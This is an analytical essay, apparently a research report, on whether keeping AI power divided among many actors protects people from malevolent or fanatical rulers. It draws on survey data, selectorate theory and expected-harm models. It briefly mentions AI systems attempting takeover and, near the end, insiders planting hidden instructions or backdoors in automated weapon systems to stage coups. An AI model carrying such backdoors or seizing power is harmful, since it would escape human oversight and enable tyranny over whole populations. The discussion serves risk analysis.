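# Malevolent and fanatical rulers in a world where AI power stays divided

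## The question and the background it needs

Much of the writing on the dangers of advanced AI concerns takeover, in which one government, company or AI system gains so much power from the technology that nobody else can resist it. A common recommendation is to keep power divided among several independent actors with advanced AI, so that none can dominate the rest. Researchers call such a world multipolar, and they call a world permanently dominated by one actor a singleton. But dividing power between rulers doesn't determine how each treats the people under his control, and a cruel or fanatical ruler could in principle rule part of a multipolar world for a very long time.

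Suppose twenty powers have AI of roughly equal strength, and a sadist rules one of them. The other nineteen have familiar kinds of government, some more decent than others. He attacks no neighbour, keeps his treaties and pays his debts, but he tortures people inside his own borders because he enjoys it. What protects them? People usually answer that rival powers would hold him in check, that his victims could leave, or that outsiders would intervene. Each of these has worked before, but it is less clear that they would work here, because he has given his rivals no reason to fight him, he controls the border, and his AI is as good as anyone's.

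The sadist is a *controller*, meaning the person, regime, firm or faction with the final say in some *domain*. A domain is the territory, people, machines and computing power that a controller governs. A controller's *subjects* are everyone who lives under him, including any digital minds (minds that run on computers, whether AI systems or emulated brains) that can suffer. An *s-risk*, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. David Althaus, a co-author of the two main texts on this subject, puts the threshold in a forum comment at vastly more suffering than now exists on Earth. By that standard, the twentieth domain is not an s-risk if it is the size of a present-day country and holds only humans, however horrible their lives are. To become one, it would have to grow a great deal, for instance by filling up with digital minds.

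### Malevolence and fanaticism

"Malevolent" here has the fairly technical meaning given in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020), which is based on four personality traits that psychologists group as the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive for one's own ends, with indifference to morality. Narcissism is an inflated sense of self-importance and a need for admiration. Psychopathy involves callousness, boldness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt, and sadism is pleasure in other people's pain. The traits tend to occur together, and all of them come in degrees. Many people flatter their boss or enjoy a political opponent's minor embarrassment, but Althaus and Baumann apply the word only to the few who show clear signs of very high levels of at least some of these traits. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao.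 Stalin gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims. Hitler had the hanging of the 1944 plotters filmed and, according to his minister Albert Speer, watched the film again and again.

These diagnoses were made after the men had died, and Althaus and Baumann concede that historians may look harder for dark traits in leaders who did great harm. They also point to people who rose within fairly autocratic systems and governed comparatively well, such as Atatürk, Lee Kuan Yew and Gorbachev. This suggests that a ruler's character makes some difference independently of the political system, although nobody has measured how much.

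Of the four traits, only sadism makes suffering a goal. The other three help a person win power and remove whatever might have stopped him from using it cruelly, but a pure narcissist in charge of a domain may only want to be glorified, for example with statues.

This report takes its definition of fanaticism from *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), an essay by Althaus, Clare Harris and others. Fanaticism combines absolute certainty about both facts and morals, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. The dangerous form requires a high level of all three. A Nazi who thought his racial theories were only probable would remain open to changing his mind, and hatred without a willingness to use violence stays inert. Strong conviction alone isn't fanaticism. Martin Luther King Jr.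 held views that were radical for his time, but he listened to evidence, sought allies across racial lines and opposed violence.

Malevolence and fanaticism can occur separately. The serial killer Ted Bundy was malevolent but not a fanatic. A suicide bomber may be a fanatic without being unusually callous or vain, and he is willing to die for his cause, which self-centred people rarely are. *David Althaus's Shortform* describes the difference in motive: a sadist enjoys inflicting suffering, whereas a fanatic may believe it is morally good to inflict it on wrongdoers, who can include everyone outside the ideology. The leaders of fanatical movements, however, are usually both malevolent and fanatical, as Stalin, Mao, Hitler and Pol Pot plausibly were. An ideology gives a person with strong dark traits a justification for the violence he is already inclined to, and followers too devoted to notice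 what he is like.

Greed and indifference also cause suffering on a large scale, but a ruler's motive affects how long the suffering lasts. If a greedy ruler were offered everything else he wants on condition that the suffering stops, he would accept, because the suffering was only a means to money. An indifferent ruler would accept too, if heGave up nothing by doing so. In the comment quoted above, Althaus makes a similar point about people who value wild nature. The suffering of animals is a by-product of what they love, and they might let someone remove it. A sadist would refuse the offer, as would a fanatic who thinks that his enemies deserve their pain. This is why the argument concentrates on malevolence and fanaticism in a world with advanced AI. Machines could harvest the rubber for a ruler like Leopold II, the Belgian king whose private colony in the Congo was among the worst atrocities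 since 1800. He would then have no reason to mutilate his workers, though he would also have no reason to feed them. A sadist would still want to hurt people even if machines did all the work.

Real motives are mixed. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists the ten worst intentional mass killings since 1800 and judges fanaticism a major driver of eight. It attributes Leopold's Congo mainly to greed and the First World War mainly to competition between states, but notes that colonial racism and fervent nationalism played a part. Restricting the list to intentional killing excludes the famines of British India and of Mao's Great Leap Forward, which could make the argument circular. Althaus replies that intentional does not mean fanatical, because people also kill on purpose for land, money or vanity. That seems right, but it doesn't show that ideology caused the killing. A commenter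 on the LessWrong copy of the paper suspects that ideology often merely accompanies wars of conquest that would have happened anyway.

A sociologist commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* raised a different worry, that dangerous ideologies can look moderate and rational from the inside. The commenter's example was the killing of between 500,000 and a million people in Indonesia in 1965–66, with encouragement and intelligence support from Western powers that presented themselves as defenders of freedom. Althaus replied that fanatical anti-communism drove the American role, against liberal principles. This reply preserves the definition of fanaticism, but if every atrocity that a liberal state supports counts as a lapse into fanaticism, the claim that fanaticism causes atrocities becomes rather easy to confirm. The reply also implies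 that nobody can identify the dangerous controllers in advance by looking at their constitutions.

### Why people recommend dividing power

The argument for keeping AI power divided starts from how bad concentrated power could be. Althaus and Baumann imagine Hitler or Stalin with obedient AI, control of the whole planet and the ability to upload his mind to a computer so that he never dies. Nobody would be left to restrain his sadism. If several powers hold comparable AI, a mistake about one actor's character no longer decides everyone's future, because anyone who attempts a takeover, whether a general, a chief executive or an AI system acting on its own account, faces opponents who can detect and resist the attempt.

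The LessWrong commenter who doubted the role of ideology made this case in its most general form. In the discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, the commenter argued that the Mongols and the European colonisers did what they did because they were so much stronger than their victims. The commenter also argued that a benevolent power offers no lasting safety, because its values may drift and others can keep it benevolent only if they are able to push back, so power should be spread out. A co-author of the essay replied that comparable strength makes costly wars more likely, that the years of American dominance from about 1990 to 2015 were among the most peaceful on record, and that the values of whoever holds power matter most.

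Both may be right, because power can be divided at more than one level. The commenter wanted ordinary people to be able to fight back against bigger agents. A world of twenty equal powers gives that ability only to the twenty controllers. The powers balance one another, but a subject in one of these domains faces a ruler with overwhelming force, as he would under a world government. The drift argument also applies inside each domain, because a controller who starts out decent may not stay decent, or may have a successor who isn't.

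### The argument in five steps

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* contains the fullest published version of the worry, in a passage on persistent multipolar worlds. The passage is about fanatics, but most of its reasoning also applies to malevolent rulers. The summary below condenses the passage and adds material on emigration from earlier in the essay.

1. Power stays divided among several controllers.
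2. A malevolent or fanatical controller holds some share of it.
3. AI lets that controller rule without the subjects' cooperation.
4. Rival powers, exit and outside intervention do not reliably protect the subjects.
5. So severe suffering can last in that domain indefinitely.

Few people have tried to refute this. *Risks from malevolent actors*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that there is very little work of any kind on malevolent actors.

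The essay's first argument for continued division (premise 1) is historical. No state has ever controlled the whole world, and even the United States after the Cold War could not remove the regimes of North Korea and Iran. Several American companies and China are developing advanced AI, none with an insurmountable lead, and nuclear deterrence may continue to make conquest too dangerous for some time. However, a sufficiently fast jump in capability could give one actor a decisive advantage, and the historical record would then be a poor guide.

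The authors also cite *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023), a question on Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions. On 16 January 2026 the forecast implied a 74% chance of a multipolar outcome, up from 67% on 30 August 2025 and close to 50% at some point in 2024. It deserves only modest weight. The question had 59 forecasters in November 2025, few enough for a handful of revisions to move the result. An October 2024 copy of the page gave a singleton 50%, with a displayed range of 17% to 74%, so the forecasters disagreed widely. The forecast also rose about 24 points in two years or less, and may have changed again since. Finally, the question is only whether transformative AI *results in* a singleton, while the argument needs the stronger claim that power stays divided for a long time afterwards.

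Premise 2 requires only one bad controller. The essay lists Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as the authoritarian states under clearly fanatical ideologies as of early 2026. Together they had about 2% of the world's population and 0.5% of its economic output. The essay argues that fanatics will probably lose ground in the long run because they reject evidence and make poor allies. Even so, they could keep some power.

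To illustrate the effect of division with made-up numbers, suppose that each of twenty controllers has a 5% chance of being malevolent or fanatical, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them is malevolent or fanatical is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. For a single world ruler from the same pool, the chance would be 5%. If the twenty domains are equal in size, the expected share of the world under such rulers is 5% in both cases. Division replaces a small chance of losing everything with a good chance of losing a part. In practice, division probably compares more favourably than this, because the contest to become sole ruler would not draw candidates at random. According to the essay, fanatical and malevolent people are somewhat more likely than others to attempt coups, and ruthlessness helps them succeed.

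AI makes the largest difference to premise 3, rule without cooperation. A conventional tyrant needs soldiers who will shoot, police who will inform and workers who will turn up, and any of them can refuse. Mass refusal sometimes brings governments down, and the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected many cases in which nonviolent campaigns changed a regime. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* sets out the much poorer record against the worst regimes. Stalin and Mao held power until they died, foreign armies ended the rule of the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge, and the regimes founded in North Korea in 1948 and Iran in 1979 had both survived to the time of writing. The peaceful revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe are a weak counterexample because they followed Gorbachev's reforms, which had already loosened Moscow's control.

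If AI systems can do the surveillance, fighting and work, a ruler's subjects lose what leverage they had. Until now, personal tyrannies have also reliably ended when the ruler died. China, for example, became far more pragmatic after Mao's death. But radical life extension or brain emulation could let a future Mao rule indefinitely.

This part of the case rests on a few historical regimes and a forecast about technology, so it is far from secure. It also assumes that the AI systems obey whoever controls them. If developers built systems that refused to take part in atrocities, and the controller could neither retrain nor replace them, he would again need someone's cooperation.

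Much of the dispute is about outside protection (premise 4), where the word "reliably" matters. An invasion toppled the Khmer Rouge, which shows that outside force can end an atrocity. The authors reply that defence may come to require far fewer resources than conquest, and that North Korea already deters far stronger states with an economy of about 30 billion dollars. They also argue that other powers often lack the will to act even when they could, and that the most oppressive regimes have closed their borders altogether.

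The conclusion is about what can happen, not how likely it is. Someone could accept all of it and still prefer a divided world to a singleton and reject a crusade against the twentieth power. The essay rejects such a crusade too, and warns that a determination to disempower fanatics at any cost would itself create a risk of conflict.

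## How much harm a small share of power can do

In the illustration with twenty equal controllers, dividing power created a 64% chance that at least one would be malevolent or fanatical (cruel, for short), but it didn't change the expected share of the world under cruel rulers. To compare suffering rather than territory, we also need to know how much more harm a ruler does as his domain grows.

### Harm and the size of a domain

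Suppose a cruel controller with a share *s* of the world's power does harm equal to *s*^*a*, where 1 is the harm he would do as ruler of everything. With *n* equal domains, each controller has a share of 1/*n*. If each has a probability *p* of being cruel, an average of *np* controllers are cruel. If total harm is the sum of the harms in each domain, expected harm is *np* × (1/*n*)^*a*, or *p* × *n*^(1−*a*). With a single world ruler, it is *p*. The table uses made-up values, *p* = 5% and *n* = 20.

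| Exponent *a* | Expected harm, one ruler | Expected harm, twenty rulers | Effect of dividing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | twenty times less harm |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.22 | about 4.5 times more harm |

Unlike the 64% figure, these averages hold even if the controllers' characters are correlated. If one ideology captured either all twenty domains or none, the chance of at least one cruel ruler would drop to 5%, but the expected harm would stay the same.

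An exponent *a* above 1 means that the harm a ruler does grows more than in proportion to his power. The usual reason for expecting this is that a world ruler has no rivals to fear and his subjects have nowhere to flee, while a ruler with a twentieth of the world might have to hold back. This assumes that rivals, exit and intervention restrain the lesser ruler, which premise 4 of the argument denies. If they don't restrain him, the main reason for putting *a* above 1 disappears.

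Some evidence also points against an exponent as high as 2. Harm per subject in this model is proportional to *s*^(*a*−1), so at *a* = 2 people in a small domain suffer much less than they would if the same ruler controlled the world. North Korea has 26 million people, about 0.3% of humanity. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, nearly half of them are malnourished, and the regime runs political prison camps where torture and forced labour are standard practice. At *a* = 2, the same regime would do about 300 times as much harm per person if it ruled the whole world. This is possible, since torture can be far worse than hunger, but it seems a lot to assume.

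An exponent of 1 fits a ruler who puts every extra unit of power to the same cruel use, which sounds more like a fanatic than a sadist. The fanaticism essay argues that moral desires tend to be harder to satisfy than selfish ones. Most people would presumably be happy with a galaxy or two for themselves, but someone who thinks justice requires punishing the wicked on the largest possible scale always has a use for more. A footnote adds that most malevolent people's preferences seem relatively self-centred and opportunistic, so they would probably be easier to persuade to give up their harmful aims in exchange for something else.

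If that is right, *a* may be below 1 for many sadists. A man who wants to watch a few thousand people suffer can do it in a small country, and would gain little from ruling the world. Dividing power then creates more positions from which someone can do this. In the extreme case (*a* = 0), a cruel ruler does the same harm whatever the size of his domain, so twenty domains produce twenty times the expected harm of one.

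The rows of the table are in different units, though. A harm of 1 might mean a few thousand victims for the easily satisfied sadist and most of the world for an insatiable fanatic. So dividing power looks worst, compared with having a single ruler, when that ruler would have done relatively little harm.

### Who wins the contest for everything

The table also assumes that a sole ruler is no more likely to be cruel than one ruler among twenty. If his chance of being cruel is *q* instead, dividing power reduces expected harm whenever *q* is greater than *p* × *n*^(1−*a*). This threshold is 5% at *a* = 1. For the more easily satisfied rulers, at *a* = 0.5, it is about 22%, so dividing power still reduces expected harm if the contest for total power would produce a cruel winner more often than that.

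There is reason to think *q* is well above *p*. Most fanatics who have held power took it in violent coups or revolutions, as Lenin and Mao did. Hitler is the famous exception, but he turned to elections only after his 1923 putsch failed, and he still used terror to dismantle democracy from within. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes this record to fanatics' dedication, group loyalty and willingness to use methods that others rule out.

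AI could weaken this selection effect. According to the essay, more kinds of people might try to seize power if they could do it by sophisticated manipulation, with little bloodshed. A commenter on the essay argued that a coup may not even be needed, because if a company wins the race to superintelligence, its chief executive or board will by default decide what the AIs do, unless the government takes some control in time. Rulers would then be selected for whatever gets people to the top of AI companies. None of this gives a number for *q*. The contests for individual domains also reward ruthlessness, so *p* may be higher than 5% as well.

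### How common the motive is

A rough starting point for *p* is how common fanatics are in the general population. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* estimates that there are 500 million to 1 billion, or 6–12% of humanity, using support for ideological violence as a proxy. The paper calls this estimate highly uncertain. Most of the surveys behind it are 10 to 20 years old, and the total depends heavily on the threshold for counting someone as a fanatic. Supporting violence is also different from wanting people to suffer for as long as possible, so the paper includes its own survey on extreme punishment.

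Researchers surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and kept 1,084 of them. To be included, participants had to pass two attention checks, say they had answered with complete honesty, and give a valid age. The researchers also excluded people who gave percentages adding up to more than 110% when asked how much of humanity deserves extremely happy lives and how much deserves unbearable pain forever.

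The main item was a statement that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. Two other items were about whether participants wanted there to be a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever, and whether they would create one. Agreement with a single statement like this doesn't mean much, so a stricter measure included only participants who agreed with the statement (at least 5 on a 7-point scale), chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserves such pain forever.

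For creating hell, 11–14% of participants in the US, the UK and Pakistan met all three conditions, as did 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. For wanting a system of eternal pain, the figures were 8–11% in the first three countries and 19–24% in the other three. For being willing to create such a system, they were 7–11% and 16–23%. The second and third conditions greatly lowered the figures. In Pakistan, 51% agreed with the hell statement, 25% also chose "forever", and 10.5% met all three conditions.

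People who wanted hell to be created also tended to score higher on a standard sadism scale, chosen because none of its items mention people deserving to suffer. The correlation was 0.25. Wanting hell to be created also correlated with several items on fanaticism, at between 0.26 and 0.37. These links are real but modest. A correlation of 0.25 means sadism scores account for only about 6% of the variation in how people rank on the hell question.

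The paper lists many caveats. Answers to abstract hypotheticals are notoriously unreliable, and a participant hurrying to earn more per hour may treat the question as a chance to condemn evil people. The online samples weren't representative, and translation may have changed the meaning of some questions. In Pakistan, only 13% of participants passed the filters, and many of those who did still contradicted themselves. A stricter sample of 748 people gave similar but somewhat less punitive results. The American and British participants also came from one recruitment platform and those in the other four countries from another, so some of the gap between the two groups may reflect the platforms.

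These percentages shouldn't be used as *p*. Setting *p* to 12% would give a 92% chance of at least one cruel ruler among twenty, but rulers aren't a random sample of survey participants, and few people who endorse hell in a survey would create one. On this last point, according to the paper, sufficiently powerful AI could make carrying out a wish about as easy as stating it. That seems plausible for someone who already controls such an AI and meets no resistance from it, but very few people would be in that position.

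### What cruel regimes have done so far

The historical record at least concerns people who held power. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. Together they killed 266 million, and the ten worst account for 181 million of those deaths, or 68%. The paper also classifies the episodes with more than 500,000 deaths, which together killed 253 million people, by regime type and motive.

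Totalitarian regimes caused 153 million of these deaths (60%), other authoritarian regimes 76 million (30%) and democracies less than 3%. Fanatical actors caused 174 million (69%) and non-fanatical ones 40 million (16%), which leaves about 39 million in neither group. Totalitarian regimes caused 138 million of the 174 million deaths attributed to fanatics. The people who made these classifications aren't historians and are unsure about many of them. Adjusting for world population would probably bring the Napoleonic Wars into the top ten and reduce the number of fanatical entries from eight to seven.

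These figures support the view that motives matter, but death tolls are a poor measure of the harm a contained tyrant does. North Korea has caused a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades, which adds little to the totals, although most of its people live in misery. Death tolls would understate the harm even more if a sadist had advanced AI, because he would have a reason to keep his victims alive.

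The three states that the fanaticism essay counts as clearly fanatical produce about 0.5% of the world's output. More than half of their people live in Iran, so a change of government there would change the count considerably. The count also leaves out rulers who are malevolent but not fanatical. If power is proportional to output, a malevolent ruler with 0.5% of the world's output would do 0.5% of the harm a world ruler would do at *a* = 1, and about 7% at *a* = 0.5.

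### One per cent of a vast future

A small share of power is reassuring today partly because the world is fairly small. The fanaticism essay argues that this may not last, and that fanatics who controlled only 1% of the accessible universe could still cause astronomical suffering.

*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) estimates that civilisation could affect 20 billion galaxies, containing about 10²² stars. One per cent of that is 200 million galaxies, or about 10²⁰ stars. At this scale, even a high exponent leaves a great deal of harm. At *a* = 2, a ruler with 1% would do one ten-thousandth of the harm that a ruler of everything would do, which is as much as the ruler of everything would do across 10¹⁸ star systems.

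The claim holds only if three things happen, any of which might not: people or their successors settle space on this scale, a cruel controller gets a share of it, and he fills that share with beings who suffer, most likely digital minds.

A different reply is that even if all of this is true, the suffering may be a small fraction of everything that matters, because the other 99% of the universe could be full of flourishing lives. The strength of this reply depends on how much weight suffering gets relative to happiness. In a footnote, MacAskill says his draft work on moral uncertainty gives bads like suffering about 4 to 10 times the weight of goods. He also expects people to create bads less often than they miss opportunities to create goods, and he thinks s-risks are difficult to reduce. So he currently suspects that making good futures better is generally a higher priority than work on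 s-risks, although he is "far from certain".

For a rough calculation, again with made-up numbers, suppose 1% of resources go to producing suffering as efficiently as the best possible society would produce happiness, and each unit of suffering counts 10 times as much as a unit of happiness. If the other 99% is as good as it could be, the total is 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89, still close to the maximum of 1. But MacAskill himself expects that if humanity survives, the future will be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. If the other 99% reaches only a tenth of its potential, the total is 0.099 − 0.10, or slightly below zero. If suffering counted 4 times as much as happiness instead of 10, the total would be about 0.06.

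Even when the total is positive, the cruel domain can be one of the most important things to fix. With a weight of 10, turning it into an ordinary domain would add 0.101, slightly more than the 0.099 gained by doubling the quality of everything else. This assumes a ruler who is very good at producing suffering; a crude police state would produce far less.

### When good and bad don't simply add up

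The calculation above is *linear*, meaning every region's contribution counts in full regardless of what happens elsewhere. On a linear view, the weight on suffering, *w*, doesn't affect the choice between one ruler and twenty. With *a* = 1 and *p* = 5%, the expected value is 0.95 − 0.05*w* in both cases.

Other views put an upper limit on how good the future can be. MacAskill and Moorhouse divide these *bounded* views by how they combine good and bad. *Joint aggregation* subtracts the bad from the good and then applies the limit to the result. *Separate aggregation* converts good and bad into value on separate curves and then adds the results. The two differ greatly when the future is large. The table assumes equal weights and the same upper and lower limits for both bounded views, that cruel domains are entirely bad and all others entirely good, and that a twentieth of the future is enough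 to come very close to either limit.

| View | Expected value, one ruler | Expected value, twenty rulers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Bounded, joint aggregation | 0.90 | about 1.00 |
| Bounded, separate aggregation | 0.90 | 0.36 |

With joint aggregation, a few cruel domains make little difference because the good ones outweigh them and keep the result near the upper limit. With separate aggregation, a single cruel domain is enough to cancel everything good elsewhere, and there is a 64% chance of having at least one. The domain could be far smaller than a twentieth. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if one flourishing solar system is enough to get more than halfway to the upper limit, then a civilisation spread over 10²² stars loses over half its achievable value when just one star system, or one part in 10²², goes to bads.

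The view on which dividing power looks much worse than gambling on a single ruler requires a lower limit on how bad things can get, which MacAskill and Moorhouse find implausible. Near that limit, vast further suffering would make almost no difference, so on this view it could be worth adding that suffering to gain a small amount of good. If we drop the lower limit and keep the upper one, expected suffering is the same with one ruler or twenty, and dividing power is slightly better because at least one domain will almost certainly be good. A separate problem with joint aggregation is that when huge amounts of good and bad exactly balance, adding one good solar system can turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly ideal one.

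Someone uncertain between these views must first decide how to compare what is at stake on each, so uncertainty doesn't automatically lead to a compromise. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example with two options. The cautious option has a 90% chance of a pleasant but limited utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If we assume that the best future is better than extinction by the same amount on every view, the ambitious option comes out far worse than extinction, because one view puts no limit on how bad a dystopia can be. If we instead compare the views in pairs, matching them where they seem to agree, the ambitious option comes out far better than the cautious one.

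## Whether balance of power protects a ruler's own subjects

We should expect a ruler with a twentieth of the world to do less harm per subject than a world ruler only if somebody restrains him. The other nineteen powers are the obvious candidates because they have their own armies, spies and AI. They also have reason to watch him closely, but mostly for signs that he is about to attack them rather than for how he treats his subjects.

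### What the balance secures

In *Politics Among Nations* (1948), Hans Morgenthau, a founder of the modern study of international relations, used "balance of power" mainly to mean a rough equilibrium among independent states. When one state grows strong enough to threaten the others, they arm themselves or form an alliance against it. For Morgenthau, the purpose was to keep the system stable and its members independent. Kenneth Waltz assumed less in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that if no government stands above the states, and the states want at least to survive, balances will keep forming whether or not anyone intends them. Waltz deliberately left out what kind of government each state has, so a democracy and a tyranny with the same capabilities count the same in his theory.

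A balance of power protects states rather than their subjects, and it doesn't protect every state. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves, partly so that none of the three would gain too much on the others. If a balance of power can survive the removal of a whole country, it can presumably also survive rulers torturing their own subjects.

Sovereignty is a government's final legal authority within its own territory, and other governments have a duty not to interfere with it. The United Nations Charter forbids members to use force against each other's territory or political independence. It also bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, except when the Security Council takes enforcement action. There are good reasons for the rule, since a strong state allowed to invade badly governed neighbours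 could use bad government as a pretext for invading almost any of them. States have also signed human-rights treaties that limit what a government may do at home, but someone still has to enforce them.

A stable balance of power can even make a cruel ruler safer. Suppose one of the other nineteen powers invades the sadist's domain to free his subjects. If it succeeds, it may end up with two twentieths of the world instead of one. Even if the remaining eighteen don't care about the subjects, they care about that gain in power, and some of them will help the sadist to prevent it.

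Something like this happened after Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia in January 1979. China, which saw Vietnam as an ally of its Soviet rival, invaded Vietnam the next month. With Chinese and American support, the Khmer Rouge kept Cambodia's United Nations seat through the 1980s, at first alone and later in a coalition. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives other examples of powers that helped brutal rulers against a third party. Hitler and Stalin cooperated for almost two years, and the Western democracies then allied with Stalin against Hitler. During the Cold War, the United States backed coups against left-leaning elected governments in Iran, Guatemala and Chile. Leopold II also owed his colony in the Congo partly to rivalry among larger powers.

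Rival powers did destroy Nazi Germany, but Germany had attacked most of them. The sadist in the example attacks nobody.

### How rivalry has helped subjects

A better argument for rivalry is that a ruler needs strength to survive it, and until now most of that strength has come from his subjects. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly described how this worked in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). European rulers who prepared for war needed money, food and recruits. Their subjects could hide grain, riot or run away, and taking everything by force was expensive. So rulers bargained with them and accepted assemblies with a say over taxes. Later governments granted wider rights in return for mass military service. A prince didn't have to be kind to make these bargains, because ruining his own people would soon leave him short of money and soldiers.

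The same pressure can make rulers harsher, though. Tilly also described a more coercive path, with Russia as a leading example, in which the state had little commerce to tax and helped landlords hold down the peasants. In 1931 Stalin told Soviet managers that the country was 50 to 100 years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up or be crushed. The industrial drive he was defending relied on the peasants' grain, but he could get that grain without keeping every peasant alive, and the seizures helped starve millions of them.

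Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), is more exact about whom a ruler has to please. The *selectorate* is everyone with some say in choosing the ruler, and the *winning coalition* is the part of it whose support he must keep. In a democracy the coalition includes millions of people, too many to pay off individually, so the ruler does better by providing things that benefit everyone, such as courts and roads. A dictator may need only a few hundred generals and officials, and he can pay them directly.

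A simplified version of the model illustrates how little a ruler may have to pay to keep his supporters. Suppose the selectorate has *S* members and the coalition has *W*. A challenger promises to split the whole state budget equally among *W* backers picked at random from the selectorate. Anyone who defects to him has a *W*/*S* chance of getting 1/*W* of the budget, so defecting is worth 1/*S* of the budget on average. The ruler can match that for all *W* of his supporters with *W*/*S* of the budget. If he needs 1,000 people out of a million, he pays them 0.1% of the budget and can spend the rest as he likes, including on higher pay for any who find his torture chambers repellent.

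In selectorate theory, people who have no say in choosing the ruler matter to him only because they provide revenue and can rebel. The theory therefore implies that ordinary people have much less protection than the slogan "every ruler depends on his people" suggests.

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that rivalry also weakens totalitarian regimes through their next generation of leaders. In a 2005 preview of his argument on Econlib, he wrote that such a regime lasts only if it solves the problem of succession. As long as freer countries exist, it must expose possible successors to outside influences that reduce their commitment, or fall dangerously behind its rivals. He therefore regards movement towards world government as the great political danger. The Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government* similarly credits the visible success of the West with an important part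 in the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, and suggests that democratisation in Spain and Portugal helped inspire Latin America in the 1980s and 1990s.

Korea suggests that the contrast with a better-off country isn't enough by itself to bring change. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* says South Koreans are more than 20 times as wealthy as North Koreans, yet the North Korean regime has outlasted the Soviet Union by decades. The contrast matters only if people see it and some of them are in a position to change something. A North Korean farmer who watches a smuggled South Korean drama sees the contrast but doesn't have the power to act on it that Gorbachev had.

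### Whether the harshest regimes have fallen to revolt

Internal protest didn't overthrow Stalin, Mao, Hitler or Pol Pot. This suggests that protest rarely removes the harshest rulers, but there are only a few cases, and they are subject to a selection effect. A regime usually gets onto a list of the harshest by lasting long enough to kill a great many people, so a similar ruler removed by an uprising in his second year wouldn't be on it.

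Romania in 1989 is probably the closest to a counterexample. Nicolae Ceaușescu had rejected Gorbachev's reforms, and his forces shot protesters in Timișoara. Within days much of the army changed sides, and soldiers executed him on Christmas Day. But his police state, though brutal, killed far fewer people than Stalin's, and other communist governments in the region had just given way.

Francisco Macías Nguema of Equatorial Guinea fits the description of a malevolent controller fairly well. In the 1970s he killed or drove into exile a large part of the country's small population. His nephew Teodoro Obiang, a senior officer, overthrew him in 1979, after the killings had begun to reach the ruling family. Selectorate theory would predict this outcome, since Macías stayed in power through years of terrorising ordinary people and fell when he became a danger to the people he relied on.

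In both Romania and Equatorial Guinea, soldiers stopped obeying the ruler. Protest can give soldiers a reason to disobey, but it is hard to think of a very harsh regime that protest brought down while the army and police stayed loyal.

### What changes when machines do the work

Soldiers matter less if weapons operate themselves. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), military leaders will inevitably conclude that faster and possibly cheaper AI systems should replace human operators. The paper says human control has helped avoid nuclear war, sometimes through disobedience, and asks whether military AI could allow such disobedience. It also suggests that each country might be wise to insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their forces. This is one of the few ways a balance of power could incidentally help a ruler's subjects,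 because rivals would demand human soldiers for their own safety. How much it helped would depend on the terms, since a treaty that required one trusted officer at each missile base would not protect a crowd from police drones.

The automation of surveillance is further along. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people in 1989 and ran well over 150,000 informers, in a country of 16 million. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic reduction in the cost and labour of surveillance on this scale, because software can collect the data and pick out suspects. Informers could also look away, exaggerate or warn a friend. Software may make errors too, but it won't spare people out of sympathy unless someone built it to.

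Workers might keep their leverage longer than soldiers and informers do. They don't lose it just because labour's share of income falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in twelve industrialised economies, technology that reduced labour's share would still raise wages. Workers in such an economy produce a great deal, so a ruler who harmed them would lose by it. He can ignore them without loss only once machines can replace them cheaply in nearly everything. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that at this later stage, states that live mainly off taxes on AI capital will lose their incentive to look after citizens, so legislatures should pass laws such as a tax on AI use while governments still have reason to do so. That may help in a democracy, but a cruel ruler would collect the tax himself, and it would give him the kind of income that makes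 him independent of his subjects.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) concludes that dictators need supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, but would no longer need them if AI that followed the dictator's commands could do these jobs. In the illustration above, *W*, the size of the winning coalition, would then fall towards zero, though perhaps not smoothly. If the ruler still needs ten engineers to maintain his systems, and only twenty people alive could do the job, the formula gives the ten engineers half the budget. They would have enormous leverage until AI could maintain itself, and could use it to demand an end to the torture or luxuries for themselves.

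Coups would still be possible, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that automated armies could make them more likely, since insiders could plant hidden instructions or backdoors in the systems that control the weapons. But whoever won would inherit an army that obeys one person, and his subjects would have no more power over him than they had over his predecessor.

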